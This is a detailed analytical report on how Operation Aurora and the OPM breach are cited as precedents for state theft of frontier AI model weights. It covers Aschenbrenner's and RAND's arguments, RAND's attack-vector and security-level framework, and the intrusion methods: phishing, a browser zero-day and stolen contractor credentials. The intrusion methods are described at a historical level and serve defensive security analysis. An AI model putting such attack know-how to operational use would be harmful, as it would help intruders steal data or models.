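# The OPM breach and Operation Aurora as precedents for state theft of AI model weights

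## How the two breaches are used in arguments for protecting AI models

Operation Aurora was a series of intrusions in 2009 into Google and dozens of other firms. In the OPM breach of 2014 and 2015, hackers stole security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles personnel matters for the US federal government. Investigators traced both operations to China. Although neither involved AI, both are now cited in arguments that the companies building the most capable AI systems must protect them against foreign governments. What can we learn from them about whether a state could steal a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time?

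Two texts from 2024 mention both breaches. *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has a chapter on the security of AI companies titled "Lock Down the Labs". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a more technical report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, catalogues the ways an attacker could steal a model and the defences needed against each grade of attacker. The mentions are so brief that a reader could miss them, which matters in judging how strongly the precedents support the case for protecting AI models.

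### What a thief could take

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. The developer's computers adjust these numbers during training until the model performs well. As RAND explains, this takes a great deal of computing power, data and engineering, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the model takes far less, and RAND put the cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief with the weights would need enough chips to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the file. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions would not apply to the stolen copy.

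Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques for building better models. Someone who learns a rival's techniques must still buy chips, gather data and train a model. But the techniques apply to every model trained afterwards, whereas stolen weights are one finished model that newer ones will overtake.

Weights are also harder to leak than techniques. An engineer can memorize a technique, but a weights file ran to terabytes in 2024, and defenders can use that size to slow a theft. RAND suggests, among other measures, letting researchers run code on a server that holds the weights while capping its output at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to copy out. A thief could compress the weights or take only part of them, so RAND advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. A file a tenth of the size would still take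 nearly three decades. These estimates hold only if every route to the weights has such a cap.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's premise is that by about 2027 American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the intellectual work of humans, and that the more capable systems that follow would decide military competition between the United States and China. If he is right, the American investment is worth little once a rival can copy the systems.

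Leopold Aschenbrenner concedes in *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4's weights would have helped the Chinese government little. He most fears a later theft, once a company has a model that can do AI research by itself. China could copy that model, use it for AI research and start an "intelligence explosion", a burst of accelerating AI progress, just as the American developer was about to do the same. The United States would then lose its lead and the extra time that lead would have given it to make the systems safe. He adds that terrorists or smaller hostile states could also steal a model and run it without its safeguards.

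Aschenbrenner considers the theft of algorithmic secrets a more immediate concern than the theft of weights. He estimates that better algorithms increase training efficiency roughly threefold each year, or about a hundredfold over four years, so a competitor without them might need ten to a hundred times as much computing power to keep up. By comparison, he thinks US export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. He also expected developers to run short of training text, and thought they were already working on methods for getting past this "data wall". He forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in 2026.

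Aschenbrenner then argues that foreign intelligence services are far more capable than most people in the industry suppose, and that the companies protect themselves about as well as an ordinary start-up. His evidence on the companies is uneven. The strongest piece is a US indictment, according to which a Google employee copied source files into Apple Notes on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network without the company catching it at the time. He also cites Google DeepMind's published safety framework, which has security levels from 0 to 4. He reads it as an admission that the company is at level 0, when it would need level 3 against a state like North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against a priority effort by the strongest states. Much of the rest is anecdote about loose talk at San Francisco parties and screens visible through office windows.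 He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought China was downloading American AI research every night but called this his own assumption.

Securing weights against a state would require new hardware and differently designed data centres, which engineers would have to build and fix over several rounds. Aschenbrenner thinks this would take years. A company that starts only when it already has a dangerous model would therefore have to choose between continuing unprotected and stopping until the defences are ready.

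Aschenbrenner finally argues that companies cannot protect model weights alone. He cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would reduce the chance of theft to single digits. Aschenbrenner proposes measures including data centres that are disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and staff who hold security clearances and work in rooms built for classified material. He grants that the government's own security record is imperfect, and the OPM breach is part of that record.

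In reply to the objection that strict security would slow research, he argues that a country keeping 90 per cent of its speed and all of its secrets does better than one at full speed whose rivals get everything. He calls the problem a tragedy of the commons because each company still has a commercial reason to skip the precautions. He also doubts others' claim that America could lose its secrets and still win by moving faster, partly because China may be able to build power plants and data centres more quickly, and partly because a lead of one or two months would leave no room for caution, whereas a lead of one or two years might.

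However, Aschenbrenner believed in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was not putting its full effort into espionage. He therefore thought defences only had to stay ahead of the espionage already under way, and could be strengthened as it increased.

### Two lines in a list

Aschenbrenner uses both breaches to support the step of his argument about what states can do. He lists sixteen things that "nation-states (or less advanced actors)" have managed in ordinary times. The third is "Modify Google source code", and the eleventh is "Exfiltrate 22 million security clearance files from the USG", meaning copy them out of the US government's networks without permission. He does not name or date either breach or say who was responsible, but readers who know the history will recognise Operation Aurora in the third item and the OPM breach in the eleventh.

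The other items include breaking into any iPhone with just a phone number, reading information from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and exposing the financial details of 110 million customers through a heating and ventilation system. The attackers vary too. The item about getting into an atomic weapons programme cut off from outside networks almost certainly refers to Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear facilities, which news reports attribute to the United States and Israel. The list is therefore better evidence about capable attackers in general than about China.

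Each item on the list shows that an attack of its kind has succeeded at least once. The list contains no failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Removing the OPM and Aurora entries would not undermine the argument, because fourteen items would remain and the steps about the value of the models, the state of company security and the time needed do not depend on the list.

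Aschenbrenner develops a historical example from the atomic bomb, in which scientists chose to keep a result secret, and his case for secrecy relies on it more than on either breach. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The next year in Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. With no published American figures to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path.

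### How RAND built its catalogue

RAND's report is narrower in that it covers the theft of weights but not source code, training data or architecture, and it is far more systematic. RAND interviewed 32 experts according to the report's methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. Six more were national security officials who specialised in information security.

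RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, from these interviews and published work, and grouped them into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribery, a planted job candidate or an armed break-in. RAND normally required evidence that someone had used a vector successfully against a real system. It made exceptions for vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, including several of the AI-specific ones, and for vectors that several experts said states had used, though no public evidence showed this. In a few cases RAND had no direct example and offered an analogous one.

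To assess how likely different attackers were to succeed, Nevo and colleagues then defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | Resources behind one operation | Who might run it | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
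| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The strongest states, on their few highest priorities | SL5 |

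Nevo and colleagues give each combination of vector and class a feasibility score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means a chance above 80 per cent. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection, roughly SL1, plus whatever particular defence the vector is meant to overcome. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief nearer to the weights. Stealing the model may take several such steps in a row, so a score of 5 for one vector does not mean that the thief has a chance above 80 per cent of obtaining it.

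The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, adjusted through rounds of comment and workshops. Documented attacks mainly moved the scores toward feasibility. If an expert called a vector infeasible for a class of attacker that had been documented using it, RAND disregarded the claim. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals and much less about states.

The security levels list measures based on these judgements. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly and must work through restricted interfaces. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data and four layers of defence, each meant to hold if all the others fail. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where the company serves the model to users through specialised hardware. RAND defines SL5 as a system that one "could plausibly" claim would stop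 most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and that getting there would probably take help from the national security community. It estimated that developing and installing the critical defences against the most capable attackers might take about five years from the report's publication, or until about 2029, but it gave this figure as an example, with no supporting calculation. Companies could carry out most of RAND's urgent recommendations, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights, within about a year.

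Not all of the experts accepted this ranking of security levels. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The breaches are relevant to that dispute only if someone can work out which class of operation each one was, and RAND does not assign a class in its entries on them.

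### Where RAND cites the breaches

RAND's main text refers to the Google intrusion once, and an appendix that gives examples for each attack vector refers to Operation Aurora once and OPM twice. The main text lists Google, along with Microsoft, US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, among "famous examples" of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The footnote cites a 2010 *Wired* article by Kim Zetter, "'Google' Hackers Had Ability to Alter Source Code". That is close to Aschenbrenner's item about modifying Google's code, but it is a weaker finding because hackers who could alter the code may not have done so.

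RAND's appendix names Operation Aurora in the introduction to the category "Running Unauthorized Code", as an example of attacks in which the intruder picks a victim first and then looks for a weakness in that victim's systems. In one sentence, citing a Council on Foreign Relations web page, RAND states that the operation compromised the trade secrets of leading US companies through a targeted phishing campaign, meaning deceptive messages aimed at particular people. The catalogue lists phishing separately, under social engineering. RAND acknowledges that running malicious code overlaps with many of its other categories, but it links Aurora only to the category as a whole, not to any single vector with a score.

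RAND lists the OPM breach twice, both times citing a 2016 *Wired* article by Brendan Koerner. Under social engineering, among the examples of spear-phishing (phishing tailored to one person or organisation), RAND describes it as the largest breach of federal data in US history and says it "is thought to be" the result of social engineering that gave the attackers legitimate credentials. Under supply chain attacks, in the part on vendors with access to information, RAND says that a hacking group based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and that the breach affected tens of millions of SF-86 records, the forms that applicants for a security clearance fill in. The two entries are compatible accounts of the same intrusion, not independent evidence.

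Judging by the report's scores, the OPM examples have little to do with states in particular. Nevo and colleagues gave social engineering a 5 for criminal syndicates and insiders, the same as for the strongest states, and a 3 even for amateurs. The score for the vendor route rises from 2 for criminals to 4 for the strongest states. The report counts eight vectors that are likely to be beyond everyone except leading states, and it uses neither breach as an example of any of them. RAND uses OPM to show that a known method works against real organisations, and relies on other examples and the experts' judgement to argue that a determined state can do things no criminal can.

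Each breach is one example among hundreds in Nevo and colleagues' catalogue, and removing both would leave all 38 attack vectors in place, since the catalogue has other examples of social engineering and of attacks through vendors. Nevo and colleagues were more concerned that the public record is incomplete than about any single case. Many of the national security experts they consulted said the great majority of well-resourced state attacks known to them had never become public. If so, a list of famous breaches understates what states can do, and the best operations are the least likely to appear on it.

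Aschenbrenner probably took several of his examples from RAND's report or its sources, so the two texts don't count as independent sources. He recommends the report as the best public resource on the subject, and his line about the 110 million customers nearly repeats its wording on the theft of data from the retailer Target.

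## Operation Aurora: the 2009 intrusion into Google and other firms

On 12 January 2010 Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced in the blog post *A new approach to China* that an attack from China had led to the theft of intellectual property. He wrote that Google had detected the attack in mid-December and had since found that at least twenty other large firms had also been targeted. Two days later the security company McAfee published the first technical details. Its analysts called the attack Operation Aurora because "Aurora" appeared in a file path inside two of the malicious programs, and they believed it was the attackers' own name for the operation. Google revealed little more at the time, so much of what is known about events inside the company comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

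### From one click to the source code

The theft began with an instant message to a Google employee in China, according to a person with direct knowledge of the investigation cited in *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010). The employee clicked a link in the message, which opened a web page the attackers had prepared. McAfee described the same method at other victims, who received the link by email or instant message from what looked like a trusted source.

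Code on the page then exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* (2010), the employee did not have to install or approve anything. The exploit downloaded a program, which installed a Trojan (hidden software that gives an outsider control) and set it to load whenever the computer started. The Trojan contacted a remote server, through which the attackers could view, create and change information on the machine. The connection imitated SSL, the encryption that secure websites used, making it harder to distinguish from normal browsing. The servers were in Illinois, Texas and Taiwan, and the attackers ran some of them through stolen customer accounts at the hosting firm Rackspace.

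The browser flaw was a zero-day in the sense that no fix existed when the attackers used it. Microsoft later admitted it had known about the flaw since September 2009, and it released a fix on 21 January 2010. McAfee's chief technology officer, George Kurtz, said the attackers used several unknown flaws, including this one (Krebs on Security, 2010), but McAfee's technical post covers only this one.

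Dmitri Alperovitch of McAfee said he had never seen commercial companies outside the defence industry face such a sophisticated attack. Zetter (2010), in *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show*, described an unprecedented combination of encryption, stealth programming and an unknown browser flaw. However, McAfee also noted that the only exploit then known failed against Data Execution Prevention, a safeguard that Internet Explorer 8 switched on by default. According to eWeek, the attackers were targeting Internet Explorer 6, which was more than eight years old. A current browser could therefore have stopped this exploit, although researchers soon wrote versions that got past the safeguard.

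The attackers moved from the first computer to those of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They seemed to know exactly which developers they wanted. Markoff reported that they had access to Moma, an internal directory with details of each employee's work, and may have used it to choose them. They eventually gained control of the developers' source-code repository, the system programmers use to store and share every version of their software. They copied software from it to computers at Rackspace, and investigators did not know where it went next.

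It is unclear how long the operation lasted. Markoff's source described a raid of less than two days in December. *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013) cites former officials who said the attackers had been inside Google's servers for at least a year. The Washington Times (2010) dated the start of the wider series of attacks to the summer of 2009, while investigators at one unnamed Silicon Valley company found traces more than two years old. These accounts are compatible if the December raid came at the end of a much longer intrusion, but there is too little public evidence to confirm this.

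### Why the repositories were easy to rob

In March 2010 McAfee published a paper on source-code repositories, and Kurtz and a colleague presented it at a security conference. CRN's *RSA* reported that Kurtz thought many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their code open to almost anyone already inside the network. He said companies that protected their money the way they protected their code would be broke. Repositories also kept few records of who had used them, so a company might never notice a theft.

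McAfee used Perforce, the repository software at Google, as its example and found that the software sent passwords across the network unencrypted, let anonymous users create accounts and ran with more privileges than it needed. The vendor, Perforce (2010), replied that hackers looking for a company's intellectual property would naturally look where the company keeps it.

According to CRN, McAfee's researchers said these bugs had made the code easy to reach. But Alex Stamos, a partner at the security consultancy iSEC Partners, told CIO that the attackers did not need to break into the repository software, because they already controlled the computers of engineers who had permission to use it. That fits Markoff's account better, and it means that repairing Perforce would probably not have prevented the theft. Stamos thought the bigger problem was that most engineers had access to far more than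 their work required, so the attackers could reach a lot from a few machines. At Google, about 8,000 engineers could use a Perforce server that held some 600 gigabytes of data.

McAfee sold security products, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Kurtz and Stamos agreed that the main weakness was how few obstacles an intruder met after getting past the outer defences.

### What the attackers took

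Google confirmed the theft of intellectual property, but Drummond did not specify what was taken. He also wrote that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had apparently failed. They reached two accounts and saw only details such as the creation date and the subject lines of emails. Google separately found that outsiders had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other activists, most likely after stealing passwords or infecting the owners' computers. Drummond said this had not involved a breach of Google, so those accounts are not part of what Aurora obtained.

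The best-known item is the code of Gaia, the system that let users sign in once for nearly all of Google's services. Markoff reported its theft in April 2010. At about the same time, *Google Attackers Gained Access to Computer Code* (Worthen and Vascellaro, 2010) reported that attackers had reached the login code and a repository with code for Google's other online applications. Each report relies on one anonymous source, possibly the same person, and Google declined to discuss the details with Markoff. The theft of Gaia's code is therefore likely but less certain than the theft of intellectual property in general. The attackers do not appear to have taken users' passwords.

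In 2013 Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed current and former US officials, that the attackers had also entered a database of court orders for the surveillance of Google users. The database covered thousands of orders over several years, including classified ones aimed at foreign spies and diplomats. China could have used it to learn which of its agents the United States was watching, and then to move them or feed false information to the investigators. The officials did not know how much the attackers had learned. An FBI assessment looked at whether people under surveillance had changed how they communicated, and found no damage to national security.

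David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, gave this account some support at a conference in 2013. He said attackers had been looking for Microsoft accounts under wiretap orders, and he mentioned the campaign against Google. Microsoft then denied that the campaign had compromised its servers, and Aucsmith said he had not meant to cite any specific company findings.

Nakashima also wrote that Drummond's 2010 post had announced the theft of the source code for Google's search engine, but Drummond did not mention source code in the post.

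### Did anyone modify Google's code?

Situational Awareness goes further than the public evidence when it describes states that "Modify Google source code". Kurtz said only that attackers inside a repository could copy, change or add code as they liked, and McAfee's analysis of the Trojan showed only that they could change files on an infected computer.

Markoff wrote that one of the most alarming explanations for the theft was that the attackers meant to plant a secret entrance in Gaia and have Google install it in its data centres around the world. Independent specialists told him this would have been remarkably difficult, especially once Google's security team knew about the theft. He reported no evidence of an attempt. The attackers copied Google code and probably had the ability to change some of it, and it is hard for outsiders to rule out a secret modification.

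RAND, by contrast, understates the attack. "Targeted phishing campaign" fairly describes the messages but omits the zero-day, without which a click on the link would not have given the attackers control of the computer. RAND's separate entry for zero-days lists Stuxnet as an example but not Aurora. Adding the zero-day would make Aurora a stronger example of technical skill, but it would not prove that the attacker was a state. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, and a criminal group could afford the cheaper ones.

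### How many companies were hit

In January, Google counted at least twenty other companies. The security firm iDefense counted at least 33, and some later accounts give 34 or more. Alperovitch, who had investigated the attacks for McAfee, wrote of "two dozen other companies" in *Revealed*, his 2011 paper on another hacking campaign. The counts may differ partly because some include every company the attackers targeted and others only those they got into.

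Besides Google, only Adobe, Akamai, Juniper Networks and Rackspace publicly confirmed that they had been targets. Adobe said it had learned of the attack on 2 January and had no evidence that anyone had compromised sensitive information, according to Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property*. Press reports named other companies as targets, including Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley and Dow Chemical.

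This silence makes it difficult to say what Aurora achieved outside Google. Kurtz said that attackers had downloaded code from some of the companies, but he did not say which ones. The break-ins also may not all have been part of one operation. Investigators told Markoff that the intrusions were similar in some ways but differed significantly in others, such as the malicious software used.

### The evidence against China

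Drummond wrote that the attack originated in China but did not directly accuse the Chinese government. Helft and Markoff (2010) reported in *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* that it was still unclear who was responsible. Investigators later traced the attacks to computers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Lanxiang Vocational School. Both schools denied involvement, and the investigators acknowledged that someone might have routed the attack through these computers to hide its origin.

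Security companies looked for clues to the attackers' identity in the malware and the servers behind it. iDefense blamed agents or proxies of the Chinese state. HBGary concluded that the code came from a Chinese-language developer but could not link it to any government body. In 2012 Symantec attributed Aurora to a group it called Elderwood, after a word in the attackers' code. The group, which Dell SecureWorks called the Beijing Group, had gone on to attack defence suppliers and many other companies. Shared internet addresses, domain names and malware can show that the same people were probably behind several attacks, but they are much weaker evidence of who those people worked for.

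The most direct claim about the Chinese leadership comes from a leaked cable from the US embassy in Beijing, in which diplomats reported a Chinese contact's statement that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had directed the intrusion. The cable describes a campaign by government operatives, security experts and recruited "Internet outlaws". According to the *Guardian*'s report on the leak, a senior Politburo member had searched for his own name on Google and found articles criticising him. All of this depends on one contact's account, and the cable provides no technical evidence.

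The choice of targets may be better evidence. A commercial rival might want source code, but would have little use for activists' email or a list of surveillance orders. A Chinese security service would want both the email and the list. The evidence as a whole makes Chinese state involvement likely, but does not establish which agency was in charge or whether the hackers were officials, contractors or freelancers.

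China has consistently denied responsibility. An embassy spokesman told Nakashima in 2013 that the government prohibited all forms of cyber attack and that China had heard many allegations without seeing "any hard evidence or proof".

### What changed afterwards

In the January post, Drummond announced that Google was no longer willing to censor its Chinese search engine, Google.cn. Talks with the government failed because Chinese officials insisted that self-censorship was a legal requirement. In an update to *A new approach to China* on 22 March, Drummond wrote that Google had stopped censoring its results and was sending visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. The company kept research and sales staff in mainland China. Officials soon threatened to revoke its licence, and Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site (Index on Censorship, *Google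 adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle*, 2010). Drummond cited the hack, the surveillance of activists and China's blocking of sites such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as reasons for the withdrawal.

Google's dealings with the US government were also difficult. Google told the FBI about the breach of the surveillance database soon after finding it, but did not tell the public. When an FBI agent came to Mountain View to investigate, the company refused him access because it had received no guarantees about the investigation's scope. The two sides argued for months over technical logs.

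Within hours of the announcement, Google said it would add a layer of encryption to Gmail, and it then tightened security in its data centres. It later redesigned how employees reach internal systems, in a programme called BeyondCorp. Companies had traditionally put their main defences around the office network and trusted the computers inside it, which helped an intruder who had taken over one machine to reach others. Under BeyondCorp, Google trusts a connection from the office no more than one from a café. It checks the user's identity and the device's condition for each request, and allows access only to the specific service the employee is entitled to use.

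This approach, now known as "zero trust", makes it harder to move from one computer to another as the Aurora attackers did. It gives less protection if the attacker controls an approved computer while its owner is logged in, because the attacker can then do anything the owner is allowed to do. Stamos's complaint about engineers with too much access would still apply unless the company also narrowed their permissions.

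Nobody has publicly shown that the stolen code caused any later harm. Experts feared that the thieves would search Gaia for weaknesses that Google had missed. Google strengthened the system's defences and kept using it, and no known attack on its users has been traced to the theft. Nobody can judge whether the other victims fared as well, because most of them never admitted losing anything.

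## The OPM breach: the theft of US security-clearance files

The OPM breach is much better documented than Aurora, because the victim was a public agency that had to answer to Congress. The fullest account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the committee's Republican staff. They spent a year conducting interviews and reviewing documents, some of which they had to subpoena. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support the report, but he objected more to how it assigned blame than to its account of events.

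### What OPM held

OPM managed background investigations for most of the federal government. Applicants for national security posts fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a 127-page questionnaire. They list their relatives and close friends, the countries they have visited and the people they know there, and where they have lived, studied and worked. They also disclose criminal records, money problems, illegal drug use and treatment for mental illness. Investigators then interview employers, friends and neighbours, and OPM kept some of the findings with the forms.

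A foreign intelligence service could use these files to find officials whose debts or secrets might make them open to bribery or blackmail, or whose relatives abroad it could threaten. The personal details would also make phishing messages more convincing. Fingerprints could expose an officer travelling under a false name and, unlike a stolen password, cannot be replaced. *Cyber Aware Case Study*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, quotes Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the National Security Agency, calling the files a "gold mine" for a foreign service. It also quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying that China could go on using the data until the people in it "age off".

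### Two intruders at once

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the earliest known intrusion to July 2012, but investigators worked this out only from malware they found in 2015. OPM learned of a problem on 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told it that a third party had spotted data leaving the agency's network.

The committee called this intruder X1. OPM and US-CERT decided to watch X1 for a while to learn what the intruder was after. While they watched, X1 copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that such documents would help an attacker understand how the systems were built, and might contain account names and the addresses of important machines.

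By late May X1 was getting close to the background files and had installed keystroke loggers on several database administrators' computers. CBS News reported that Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, decided that the danger of acting too early had passed and that leaving X1 inside was the greater risk. On 27 May OPM expelled X1 in an operation it called the "Big Bang".

However, OPM wrongly believed it had cornered the only intruder on its network (Krebs on Security, 2016). A second intruder, X2, had logged in on 7 May with credentials belonging to KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and had then installed malware and a backdoor (a hidden way back in).

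In June X2 connected to servers that supported background investigations and probably reached OPM's mainframe for the first time. X2 copied the background files from 3 July into August, according to an official timeline described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). Also in July, press reports about X1 forced OPM to acknowledge the earlier theft. The agency said no personal information had left the network, but did not mention that the stolen documents concerned the background-investigation systems. The committee later found that X1 had taken the names and partial Social Security numbers of some contractors, and accused OPM of misleading the public.

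In October, X2 moved from OPM's network into an Interior Department data centre that stored federal personnel records, and copied those records on 15 December. X2 copied the fingerprints on or around 26 March 2015.

OPM discovered X2 on 15 April 2015, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint login. The agency had recently installed a tool for decrypting network traffic, and a contractor on its security team noticed suspicious connections to opmsecurity.org. Someone had registered the site a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's civilian name. US-CERT then entered the details into Einstein, the government's intrusion-detection system, and within days found signs of the December theft in old traffic records. Einstein had not raised the alarm while X2 was removing the files because it could detect only malware that analysts had already identified.

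OPM believed it had removed the intruders by 24 April. A former homeland security official told FCW that it is easier to be sure the malware is gone than to be sure the hackers are.

It is still unclear when the main intrusion began. The official timeline starts with the KeyPoint login in May 2014, but the committee found traces from December 2013 linked to the theft of background and personnel records. OPM kept too few logs to settle the date. A committee staffer said the United States would probably never learn what the attackers had touched in the roughly 17 months after July 2012, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

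### What the figures count

The official figures count people, many of whom appear in more than one set of data.

| Data | When the attackers took it | People affected | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-investigation records | July–August 2014 | 21.5 million | 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners |
| Personnel records | December 2014 | 4.2 million | Current and former federal employees, of whom about 3.6 million are also among the 21.5 million |
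| Fingerprints | Around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million | Some of the same 21.5 million people |

The total of 22.1 million people includes 21.5 million whose Social Security numbers were in the background databases and about 600,000 who lost only their personnel records, according to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*. It leaves out friends, relatives and referees whose names and addresses appeared on someone else's form, so the attackers obtained information on more than 22.1 million people.

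OPM, Congress and the intelligence agencies all give these same figures, but the figures all come from the government's own investigation. OPM also raised its count of stolen sets of fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million in September 2015, as Dilanian (2015) reported in *Millions more government fingerprints deemed stolen*. OPM said it had found archived records that it had not previously analysed.

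Situational Awareness refers to "22 million security clearance files", but that is roughly the number of people affected, not the number with clearance files. The background records covered 1.8 million people who had not applied for anything. They also included the shorter forms SF-85, for non-sensitive jobs, and SF-85P, for positions of public trust, which many federal workers fill in for a background check without seeking a clearance. The number of people with clearance files must therefore be below 19.7 million, although OPM's figures do not show how far below.

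RAND makes a similar mistake when it refers to "tens of millions of SF-86 records". Some people had been investigated several times and may have had several records each, so the statement could be true, but the official figures do not support it. Neither error greatly misstates the scale of the theft.

### The defences OPM lacked

When the attackers arrived, 99 per cent of OPM's users needed only a password to log in. The government had long required agencies to use two-factor authentication, in which the user also presents a second proof of identity, such as an identity card. The committee concluded that OPM could have delayed or limited the theft by enforcing this rule when it first learned that hackers wanted the background files. Two-factor authentication would have helped most before 7 May 2014, because the KeyPoint password would have been useless by itself. After that date X2 had a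 backdoor, which may have worked without the password.

OPM could also see little of what was happening on its network. It started logging traffic in and out of the main background-investigation system only in March 2014, after it learned about X1. RAND later put both multifactor authentication and access logs in SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. In these respects, OPM fell short of the lowest standard RAND proposes for AI companies.

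Encryption might not have done much to protect the files. Andy Ozment of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that an attacker with a valid user's credentials can read encrypted data just as the user can. OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, said some of the agency's systems were too old to encrypt.

OPM's inspector general had warned since 2005 that the agency's data was vulnerable to hackers, and reported a "significant deficiency" in 2014, according to GCN (2016). Yet OPM spent only about $7 million a year on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2015. Its 2015 spending was the lowest of the 24 agencies in the House Oversight Committee's table for that year. The Small Business Administration spent $10 million and NASA $107 million.

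The committee blamed OPM's culture and leadership more than its technology. Cummings replied that the Republican staff had overlooked the contractors' role, since the attackers had used a login from the contractor KeyPoint and the government set weak security requirements for such firms. Both explanations are plausible, because KeyPoint lost control of the password and OPM let anyone who had it into its network.

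OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015, and Seymour left the following February. By mid-2016 the agency had introduced two-factor login for all users and allowed remote access only from government-owned computers. The committee recommended that all agencies move toward zero trust, the approach Google had adopted after Aurora. Its chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said the government was a decade or two behind the private sector. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that OPM still had not carried out 29 of the office's 80 recommendations or changed some passwords that predated the breach.

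### How the attackers got the login

RAND cites OPM as an example of both social engineering and an attack through a vendor. The committee's findings support the vendor account. According to Dark Reading, Wagner told the committee's investigators that the attackers had stolen KeyPoint's credentials for OPM's remote-access system and then moved through the network as if they were a legitimate contractor.

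The evidence for social engineering is weaker. Ozment testified that the attackers had probably obtained the credentials that way, but the official timeline of July 2015 lists the method as "unknown". RAND is therefore right to say only that the breach "is thought to be" the result of social engineering. But RAND also includes it among examples of spear-phishing, although the official timeline mentions no phishing message or recipient. An attacker could also have taken the password from an infected computer.

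Both of RAND's entries leave out X1, and the committee could not establish how X1 got into the network. The entries also do not account for the traces from December 2013, five months before X2 used the KeyPoint login. After logging in, X2 still had to obtain more powerful credentials inside the network before copying the files. The OPM case is good evidence that attackers can get in through a contractor's access, but not of how they steal that access.

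### The evidence against China

Speaking at a conference on 25 June 2015, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, publicly called China the "leading suspect" in the breach. The head of the National Security Agency had spoken there a day earlier and declined to say who was responsible.

The committee's staff said the theft discovered in 2014 was "likely" the work of a hacking group called Axiom, and those discovered in 2015 "likely" the work of another called Deep Panda. According to Federal News Network, the staff based this on similarities to the malware and methods used in other attacks linked to the groups. Security companies had tied both groups to China, but Chaffetz would say only that the attack came from overseas. The committee also thought the two operations were probably connected and possibly coordinated. The manuals stolen in the first operation would have been useful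 in the second, but there is no public proof that the second set of hackers had them.

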